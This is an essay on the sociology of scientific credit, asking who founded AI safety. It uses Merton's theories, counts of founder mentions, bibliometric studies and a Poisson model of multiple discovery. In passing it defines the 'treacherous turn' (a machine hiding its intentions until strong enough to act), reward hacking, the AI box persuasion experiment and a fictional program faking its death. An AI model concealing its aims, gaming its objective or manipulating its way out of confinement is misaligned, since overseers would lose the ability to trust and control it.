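# The sociology of scientific credit and the founding of AI safety

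## What it means to found a field, and what has to be explained

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Some researchers test whether current systems withstand hostile inputs, while others study whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Much of the work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The field is young, with its oldest organisation dating from 2000 and its first large grants from 2015.

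Histories of AI safety tend to focus on two people, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), for instance, covers the years from 2000 to 2014 mainly through their work. Yet other people voiced the same worries earlier, paid for the first organisations, ran them, or did much of the research. Sociologists of science have studied since the 1950s why credit, the public recognition that someone is responsible for an idea, a result or a field, goes to a few people. Hardly any of them have written about AI safety, so most applications of their concepts to it are inferences.

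### How the field formed

Writers worried that machines might escape human control long before anyone organised around the worry. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant form of life, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the moral consequences of automation in 1960. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, classifies the whole period from 1950 to 2000 as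 speculation and fiction.

Organisation began in 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, went out in February. On 27 July Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and safety was not yet its main business. By its account, Yudkowsky realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute changed direction as a result.

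Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, a technology author turned philanthropist, gave the university more than £70 million that year, and a small portion of it paid for the institute, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI, too, was founded before it focused on AI safety. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history (Sandberg, 2024). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

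Meanwhile, an audience was forming online. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009. The people who gathered around the two sites are known as the rationalist community.

The pace changed in 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, and within two weeks the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given $10 million for a grants programme. Most of the money was for technical research, according to an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents that poor design could cause in real-world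 systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. Open Philanthropy, soon the field's largest funder, also made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

### Why it matters who was first

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of scientific credit in a 1957 essay on disputes over priority, or who made a discovery first. *The reward system of science* (2017) summarises his framework, in which science as an institution exists to extend certified knowledge and four norms serve that end. Scientists should judge claims by impersonal standards (Merton's "universalism"), share what they find ("communism"), keep private interest out of their work ("disinterestedness") and doubt every claim until someone has tested it ("organised scepticism").

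Scientists are expected to share their results, so they cannot charge others for using them. Their reward is recognition, in the form of citations, prizes, posts, or a name attached to a law. Recognition goes to whoever reaches a result first, and a person who reaches it a year later may get nothing for the same labour. This is why Newton and others fought so bitterly over the dates of discoveries. Merton ranked the "father" of a science near the top of the scale of recognition, below only the handful of scientists who have an entire age named after them.

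Early AI safety fits this account imperfectly. Yudkowsky published most of his writing on websites, where no referee or journal fixed a date of discovery, and the people who could reward it were readers and donors. FHI was partly inside the academic system, and its researchers found that constraining. Sandberg recalls years when money was scarce and they wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills and satisfy their academic surroundings. Recognition was still valuable, because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, how people draw a field's boundaries affects which researchers count as experts and who takes part in political discussion of the subject. A reputation as a founder presumably has a similar effect, since journalists, officials and donors who are new to a subject have to start with somebody.

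### Four senses of "founder"

"Who founded AI safety?" has no single answer, because founding a field can mean at least four things: being the first to state its central idea, setting up its first institution, recruiting a following so that the work continues and grows, or turning the subject into a research programme that established scientists and funders recognise.

In *Founders, Classics, Canons*, the sociologist Peter Baehr drew a related distinction between institutional and discursive founders of sociology. An institutional founder establishes something tangible, such as a department, a journal or a society. A discursive founder supplies the basic ideas that a tradition draws on. Karl Marx was a discursive founder but founded none of sociology's institutions. René Worms was only an institutional founder, who set up an international institute and a journal of sociology in 1893, and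 few people outside the history of the discipline now know his name. Émile Durkheim was both kinds of founder. A discursive founder need not have been the first to state an idea, which is why the four senses above separate stating an idea first from building a following.

A grid like Baehr's can be drawn up for AI safety. Its entries are inferences from the chronology up to 2016, and a few are debatable.

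| | Stated the idea first | Set up an institution | Recruited a following | Made it a recognised research programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Yes, for the intelligence explosion | No | No | No |
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | No | Yes, 2000 | No | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Only for some later ideas | Yes, 2000 | Yes, from 2006 | In part |
| Nick Bostrom | Only for some later ideas | Yes, 2005 | In part | Yes, with others |
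| Dario Amodei and co-authors | No | No | No | Yes, with others |

The first column is the least settled. Good has a strong claim to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the mathematician John von Neumann came close to it in 1949. If the central idea is instead that people may give a powerful machine the wrong objective, Wiener is the better candidate. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated this problem clearly in 1960. Neither Good nor Wiener gathered a continuing group around the idea, and people like them are usually called forerunners.

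The founders of an institution should be easier to identify than those of a field, because institutions leave paperwork. Yet MIRI names three founders of the Singularity Institute, while the chapter by Burden et al. names only Yudkowsky. One chapter is weak evidence, and the difference may not be a mistake, but it is what we would expect if readers tend to credit the person whose writings they know with founding the institution.

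Yudkowsky has the best claim to having attracted the field's followers, and MIRI describes his blog posts as part of a deliberate effort to build a field. But Hanson started the blog that carried them, and Sandberg counts the blog among FHI's outreach work. Credit for gaining recognition from established scientists has the most claimants. *Superintelligence* reached a wide public, and the Amodei paper gave engineers problems to work on. The Puerto Rico meeting had a scientific committee of eleven, which included neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015).

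Only Yudkowsky and Bostrom have a substantial entry in more than one column. Durkheim also combined roles, but sociology's record counts against a rule that credit goes to people who do. Marx is among its foremost founders without having built anything, and Max Weber's institutional efforts were, on the account Baehr quotes, fragmentary and transient. The sociological cases do suggest that people get more lasting credit for ideas than for offices, and Brian and Sabine Atkins are in roughly the same position as Worms.

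Baehr would distrust any attempt to name the founders of AI safety. He thinks that nobody can literally found a discourse or a tradition, and that calling someone a "founder" explains little. Even people who set up a journal or department depended on favourable conditions and collaborators. He also separates founders, who are persons, from "classics", which are first of all texts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may well be a classic of AI safety, but its fame is poor evidence about who built the field. Colleagues at FHI discussed the book in draft for years, and Sandberg writes that associates outside the institute did most of the field building on many of its topics.

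The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, quoted by Baehr, offers one explanation for why people still name founders. He saw a founding father as a "professional symbol", so a dispute over who the founder was is really a dispute over the character of the profession. *The Two Durkheims* (Mallory and Cormack, 2018) examined nine Canadian introductory textbooks and found in all of them a story in which a few brilliant authors created sociology. Drawing on earlier work by the sociologist Raewyn Connell, it notes that Marx, Weber and Durkheim have counted as the discipline's timeless classics only since the 1960s, decades after all three had died. In AI safety, by contrast, the reputed founders are still alive and their organisations publish their own histories. MIRI, for example, calls itself the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. The claim may be true,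 but MIRI benefits from making it.

### Where the field ends

Gouldner's remark applies with some force to AI safety, whose members disagree about what belongs to the field. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions. On the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, which many people classify as AI ethics. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. On the "Engineering Conception", AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and manages them. Work then counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses those methods.

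Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss founders, but each conception of AI safety implies a different set of them. The catastrophic conception gives the familiar pair. The broad conception adds people who never belonged to the Singularity Institute's circle, including researchers in machine ethics, a field that had a name by 1987 and its own symposium in 2005, and later the critics of algorithmic bias. The engineering conception departs furthest from the received story. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that it excludes theoretical work such as Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. By that definition Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, neither founded AI safety nor worked on it.

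They prefer the broad conception because they think it best explains what the field's various projects have in common and would do most to reduce harm. Those are reasons to adopt the concept from now on, but they do not settle which concept people had in mind when they handed out the credit. On that question, their finding that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety" is evidence for the narrow conception.

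Part of the concentration of credit may therefore result from how people define the field. If they define it by the concerns of two writers, those writers will turn out to be its founders. But even under this narrow definition, Good, Wiener, Hanson and the Atkinses all belong to the field, and they receive far less credit than Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A useful explanation has to account for that difference.

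### The question and the tools

Three features of the field may help explain why credit in it is so concentrated. It is young, so a handful of people could take part in nearly every early step. It grew up on mailing lists and blogs, where a prolific writer can reach every member of a small community. It also depended for a long time on very few donors. Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60 per cent of its funding from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20 per cent from one insurance company and 20 per cent from private donors. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists more than $14.7 million in support for MIRI from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and under $900,000 from the next largest funder.

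None of these features alone explains why these particular people received the credit, but sociologists and historians have several tools for finding out. Counts of citations and mentions can show how unequal the credit is, and whether it is equally unequal among specialists and in the press. The study of multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same result independently, tests whether the ideas needed their famous authors. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's claim that every discovery is in principle a multiple. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) describes how eminent scientists receive disproportionate credit. Merton called this the Matthew effect, and it is one form of cumulative advantage, in which an early lead brings the means to enlarge it. Great-man accounts explain a development by the exceptional qualities of one person or a few, while network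 accounts explain it by a group's ties, meeting places and resources. Actor-network theory follows how people, texts, money and devices become joined in an alliance, and how observers come to attribute the work of the whole to a few of its members. Grant records show whom donors kept in full-time work, and internet forum archives show whose writing newcomers read first. Comparison with other young fields can show whether AI safety is unusual in any of these respects.

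## Measuring how concentrated the credit is

Counting names can test whether two people get most of the credit for founding AI safety, but the result depends on which sources are used. Insiders' lists show whom members of the field remember, while written histories show whom an author thinks newcomers should know about. Research papers often have a sentence near the start that traces the field to someone, which shows what researchers take for granted when writing about something else. Citations show which texts researchers found it useful or prudent to mention, and co-authorship shows who worked with whom.

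Lists, histories and origin sentences are better evidence of who gets credit for founding the field than citations or coauthorship, because people write them to say where the field came from. A researcher can cite a paper for its method, or write one with a colleague, without considering who started the field.

### Eleven founders, or two

Richard Ngo, who entered AI safety between about 2015 and 2020, posted a list of its founders on an internet forum. He counted as founders the people who had set up the field's early institutions and clusters of ideas before about 2015, and he named eleven. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson are on the list. The others are Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute; Anna Salamon, who led the Center for Applied Rationality; the researcher Carl Shulman; the blogger Scott Alexander; Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy; Wei Dai, a cryptographer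 who wrote on LessWrong; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Geoff Anders, who founded the research group Leverage.

Ngo warned that the list rested on fuzzy intuitions he had formed from gossip and other unreliable sources. He saved his full lists for later generations because the matter was socially delicate, and even this one set off a debate about why these people, and not established scientists, had started the field. The list is weak evidence of who did what, but it is better evidence of credit than Ngo's warning suggests, since credit consists largely of what people in a field say about one another. Its omissions are also informative. Brian and Sabine Atkins are missing, even though they co-founded the first institution and so fit Ngo's definition exactly.

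Burden et al. give a narrower account, with a section on 2000 to 2014 that is mostly about Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Two other contributions get a paragraph or less. One is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The other is a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on why it is hard to design a machine that neither resists nor seeks being switched off.

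The *Timeline of AI safety* names many more people. Of its 44 entries for the same fifteen years, 12 name Yudkowsky and 5 name Bostrom. The rest range from the founding of DeepMind to a remark by Stephen Hawking. Only five of Ngo's eleven founders appear in those entries, and one of them, Shulman, appears only because he took part in an experiment of Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the only people whom all three sources name for this period. The sources barely overlap in the other people they name. This may be part of how credit becomes concentrated, because a writer who has one sentence for the history of the field will choose the names that appear everywhere.

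### Credit in a single sentence

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out to measure the distance between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics. They introduced AI safety by writing that it "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". This is an example of the compression, because although the word "like" leaves room for others, they name no one else as an originator.

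In support, Roytburg and Miller cite *Superintelligence* (2014), a talk that Bostrom gave in 2015, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The oldest of these appeared fourteen years after the Singularity Institute opened. The newest is by Yudkowsky and Soares, but Roytburg and Miller attribute its argument to Yudkowsky alone. They kept the sentence in the version published in a conference's proceedings in 2026. None of this is unusual in a background paragraph, and it does not affect the paper's results. But it shows how credit spreads through citation, because readers can now cite the paper for who founded AI safety, although Roytburg and Miller did not investigate that question.

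Other recent papers differ on the field's origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also finds the field's intellectual roots in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but traces the longer history of AI safety and ethics to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes back to Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes people put into machines. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field's treatment of race, traces AI safety to a set of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which it links to eugenics.

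Two of these four papers name the familiar pair. Four papers are too few to estimate how common the attribution is, but they show that it is still not universal. The choice of starting point also seems to depend on the paper's subject. The paper that starts with Wiener is about alignment as a technical aim, and the one that starts with ideologies is about whose interests the movement serves.

### Two measures and a worked count

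Economists have simple measures of how far a few firms dominate a market, and these work for credit as well. Suppose a source contains C mentions of n people, and person i receives c_i of them. That person's share is s_i = c_i / C. With the people ranked from most to least mentioned, the top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares:

T_k = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

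H = s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. H is 1 if one person receives every mention, and 1/n if n people receive the same number. 1/H is therefore the number of equally credited people who would produce the same concentration. H complements the top-k share, which does not show how the leaders divide their portion or how many people share the remainder.

No published study seems to have calculated either measure for the founders of AI safety. The table gives them for four of the sources above, based on a hand count. Each person on Ngo's list gets one mention. In the timeline, a person gets one mention for each entry from 2000 to 2014 that names them. For the chapter, the count includes every use of a surname in the running text of the section on those years.

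| Source | Mentions | People | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Top-two share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's list | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 0.09 |
| *Timeline of AI safety*, 2000–2014 | 63 | 40 | 12 | 5 | 27% | 0.06 |
| Burden et al., section on 2000–2014 | 28 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 79% | 0.33 |
| Roytburg and Miller, origin sentence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

In the chapter, Bostrom has 13 mentions, Yudkowsky 9 and Omohundro 3, while Soares, Bill Gates and Elon Musk have one each. The top-two share is (13 + 9) / 28, or 79 per cent. The Herfindahl index is (169 + 81 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 784, or 0.33, the same as for three equally credited people. For the timeline, the equivalent number of equally credited people is 17.

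The same fifteen years have about three main figures in the chapter and about seventeen in the timeline. Part of the reason is that the chapter explains arguments while the timeline lists events, and many more people take part in events than write arguments a textbook would cover. The two sources also rank Yudkowsky and Bostrom differently, with Yudkowsky well ahead in the timeline and Bostrom ahead in the chapter.

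The figures are also fragile. Ngo did not rank his founders, so his list can only give the minimum value for eleven people, and its "top two" are any two of them. The timeline figures leave out one entry from 2014, an online debate with 20 named participants. Including it lowers the top-two share to 20 per cent and the index to 0.04. Three of Yudkowsky's twelve mentions are for separate sessions of the "AI box" experiment, a role-play in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Each session counts as much as the publication of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom gets no mention for founding FHI because that entry names nobody.

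### What the large studies count

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications statistically, cover thousands of papers, but none was designed to measure founding credit, and most do not count people.

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt to describe the field in numbers. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including fairness, explainability and value alignment. They refined their Scopus queries until samples suggested that about 90 per cent of the results were relevant. They found that research activity had risen markedly since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review, dates the growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning.

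Juric and colleagues ranked topics, techniques and journals, but not authors. The leading journal for technical work was *Expert Systems with Applications*. They acknowledged that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only as preprints or in blogs and blog comments. A study of indexed papers therefore misses much of the website writing for which Yudkowsky, one of the two reputed founders, is credited.

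Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) comes closer to the right material. It collects research on the safety of "transformative AI", partly to help donors compare organisations. The main analysis covers about 360 formal publications since 2016 from 17 organisations with an interest in safety, including MIRI and FHI. When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally among them. They admitted that the real contributions were unlikely to be equal but had no practical way to weigh them. The database also contains some blog posts and older papers, but they left both out of the analysis because their coverage was too patchy. Leaving them out was sensible for comparing organisations in 2020, but it removed nearly all the material that bears on who founded the field.

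The definition of safety research matters as much as the formats counted. Studies by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, define it broadly, which makes the founders' institutions less prominent. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the largest producers include Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. The top ten are all American or Chinese, so Oxford, the home of FHI, is not among them. Google leads when only highly cited articles count. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2 per cent of AI research and reports an average of 28 citations for a safety article, against 16 for AI articles in general. These results are roughly what one would expect from a count based on the broad "Safety Conception" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer. They measure who does the work now, so they are compatible with crediting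 Bostrom and Yudkowsky with starting it.

Roytburg and Miller did analyse people, by building a network of co-authors. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Based on which keywords matched, they classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Their network links any two people who wrote a paper together, and includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

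In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two groups counts against each of them but only once in the total. These percentages are consistent with a calculation that uses just two groups, but half the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the groups may be less separate than they appear from the overall figure.

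Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration must therefore come from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have a great many co-authors, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

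Co-authorship measures working relationships, so someone who published nothing at those twelve conferences would be absent from the network however much its members admired him. The separation may still matter for credit, because it helps explain how incompatible origin stories can persist. If safety researchers seldom write papers with people who would trace the field to an ideology, or to safety engineering, they will seldom have a co-author who objects to the sentence about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing the origin sentences of mixed teams with those of teams from one side.

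### How the counts can mislead

The top-two shares in the table average 56 per cent, but this figure means very little. An average is informative here only if the sources are independent, and histories of a small field rarely are. The *Timeline of AI safety*, for instance, relies on a single MIRI blog post from 2013 for four of its entries on earlier work, three of them from before 2000. MIRI therefore helped to decide who counts as its own forerunner. Ten papers that repeat an origin sentence from an eleventh show that the attribution is popular, but they add no evidence that it is right.

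Larger datasets can inherit earlier choices about whom to include in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier collection and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and a number of individuals, whom they chose with the help of previous surveys. They left out blog posts, which usually lack usable metadata, and acknowledged that their approach might introduce selection bias. The sample may be adequate for comparing research topics, which was their purpose, but a ranking of contributors based on it would partly reflect who was included in the earlier surveys.

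Most of the people who write a field's history stayed in it or joined because of those who stayed. The 2013 MIRI post already referred to a "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today", so the pairing is older than *Superintelligence*, and the institute Yudkowsky co-founded was one of its early users. The description may still be accurate, but a person who left in 2003, or whose organisation closed, has no blog on which to publish a rival version. Academic studies can also have a narrow scope for good reasons. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines the origins of the AI safety community closely and deliberately leaves out parallel communities. A reader who took it for a history of all work on the harms of AI would credit too few people.

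The measured concentration depends on the start date. An earlier section of the chapter by Burden et al. covers the twentieth century and mentions seven people, including Vernor Vinge, Good and Ray Kurzweil, 15 times in all. Adding those mentions to the count lowers the top-two share from 79 to 51 per cent and halves the Herfindahl index, to 0.16. Starting in 2000 suits the question of who built institutions, while starting in 1950 suits the question of who had the ideas. The timeline has a related bias, since its compilers tried to include all the important speculation from before 2000 but were more selective afterwards. Bibliometric studies that begin in 2016 or 2020 exclude the founding period.

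Timing matters less for describing attention today. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of events and grants, reports that attention and money are concentrating around a few names even as new organisations multiply. But present attention cannot show who influenced whom. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper, and people may discuss a text because it is already famous.

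The background section of *Mind the Gap!* illustrates the difficulty. Roytburg and Miller write that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. They connect one of its five problems, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend), with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. They cite the 2025 book for those scenarios, but it appeared nine years after "Concrete Problems". Yudkowsky had written on similar themes long before 2016, so he may well have influenced the paper, but a later book cannot show that he did. The evidence would have to date from before June 2016 or come from people who were there. It could include drafts, correspondence, acknowledgements, or the six authors' recollections of what they had read.

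## Testing whether several people reached the ideas independently

Dated texts can help show whether AI safety's ideas depended on its famous founders, which citation counts cannot settle. If several people reached the same idea independently, it would probably have arrived without any one of them, so being the first to state it would not explain lasting fame well. If only one person ever reached it, the great-man account looks stronger.

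### Multiples, singletons and names

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if more than one person makes it independently, and a singleton if only one person does. The standard examples of multiples are calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz developed, and evolution by natural selection, which both Darwin and Wallace proposed. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

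Of the 264 multiples that Merton (1961) examined in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, one had seven and 2 had nine. He argued that many singletons would also have been multiples if the first result had not been published. Once a result is in print, other people working on the problem usually stop, and nobody records how close they were. He also argued that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority unless they expected a rival to make the same discovery soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible arguments for Merton's view.

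The chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished. Nobody knew of them until after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how others made them again. Merton (1963) later argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the second and third discoverers are not superfluous, because an idea is more likely to be noticed if three people publish it than if one does. He also limited his claim about inevitability. Historians know who succeeded but seldom how many people tried, and if only one or two people are working on a problem, its solution may be anything but inevitable.

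An obvious weakness of the theory is that it is hard to see what could refute it, since a discovery with several authors confirms it and a discovery with one author counts as a multiple discovery cut short. Whitty (2018) points out in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* that Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". *Multiple Discovery* (2026) summarises other critics, who object that the theory overlooks what individuals contribute, such as their education, focus and passion, and that some discoveries fit the pattern much better than others.

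In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed a related principle, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the idea to Merton so that "Stigler's law" would be an example of itself, as LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* explains.

Few ideas in AI safety are named after a person, but many have names that a particular person coined. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments up to 1993, traces the ideas behind several of Bostrom's terms to older works. "Perverse instantiation" means that a machine carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Muehlhauser finds the idea in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots ordered to keep people from harm take over every part of their lives. A "treacherous turn" occurs when a machine hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.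 In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

Readers who learn an idea by the name Bostrom gave it will presumably cite him. This is reasonable if he also supplied the argument, since using an idea in a plot is different from analyzing it. But it means that the field's vocabulary is poor evidence of who had its ideas first.

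### A model of chance discovery

How many multiples should we expect if discovery is partly luck? Suppose that n people could find a certain idea, that each has the same small probability p of doing so, and that one person's success does not change anybody else's chances. The average number of discoverers is then μ = np, and the probability of exactly k discoverers is close to the Poisson distribution:

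P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

If ideas have an average of two discoverers each, the probability that nobody finds a given idea is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. The probability of exactly one discoverer is 2e^(−2), or 27.1 per cent, which leaves 59.4 per cent for two or more. The last column of the table excludes ideas that nobody finds, because historians cannot count them.

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
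|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 41.8% |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The model supports Merton in one respect. More than a quarter of ideas easy enough to attract two discoverers on average will have only one, purely by chance, so a lone discoverer is not proof of unusual genius. But the same row implies that about one in seven such ideas goes unfound, so an idea can be "in the air" without anyone discovering it.

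The bottom row is closest to the modern evidence on ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count multiples in whole populations of work, which lists of famous cases cannot do. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had anticipated them at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had independent discoverers between 1999 and 2017. Disputes at the US patent office suggest a far lower rate for inventions, about 0.02 per cent.

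Clancy also estimates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if its discoverer drops out. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the probability that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, that probability falls to 12 per cent. The annual chance is probably closer to 10 per cent for important ideas, because more people look for them. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received 26 citations over five years, while papers on other proteins received 17.

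Periods of isolation allow a rougher test. During the First World War, citations to scientists on the opposing side fell by 85 per cent as a share of the total, and the two sides' research topics diverged. American and Soviet mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked colleagues for help with one problem for twenty years before learning that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy suspects that the most important results crossed the border anyway, or that both sides found them. Still, the two communities don't seem to have worked through the same list of discoveries in either case.

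Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust, but the branches and twigs are not. The most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand. That seems to describe AI safety in the 1990s, although Clancy does not discuss it. The possible consequences of superintelligent machines were enormous, but the subject had no journal or grants, and few people were looking into it.

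### Long tails and the assumption of independence

The Poisson model assumes that discoverers do not affect one another and that every idea has the same average number of discoverers, μ. Merton's figures fit the model poorly. Under the model, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so his 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply an average of about 0.85. With that average, a collection of this size should contain about 0.3 cases with six or more discoverers, but his contained eleven.

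Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They started with more than 40 million journal articles and used a "disruption index" to find papers that had displaced earlier work. Of the later papers that cite a given paper or its references, let N_i be the number that cite only the paper, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. The index is:

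D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

A high value means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it was based on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with a score above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated papers that had displaced the same most-cited reference as siblings, or rival solutions to one problem, because two papers that both replace a third probably do the same job. As a check, they found that papers in the top 2 per cent by disruption index shared a field with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent if the match were random.

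The number of siblings had a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. With an average of two discoverers, the Poisson probability of ten or more is about 1 in 21,500. Merton's cases, 1,434 multiples collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton, and 880 from the protein database also had long tails. Li and colleagues concluded that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

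Li and colleagues infer from the long tail that multiple discoveries are not independent, and one success may make others more likely. A result can draw attention to a problem or supply what Whitty calls an "unlocking idea". Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, and both relied on a breakthrough from 2005. But a long tail can also arise among researchers who never influence one another, if some ideas attract many more of them than others. In Clancy's protein data, the most popular cluster had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. A mixture of Poisson distributions with very different averages would look much like the distribution Li and colleagues found.

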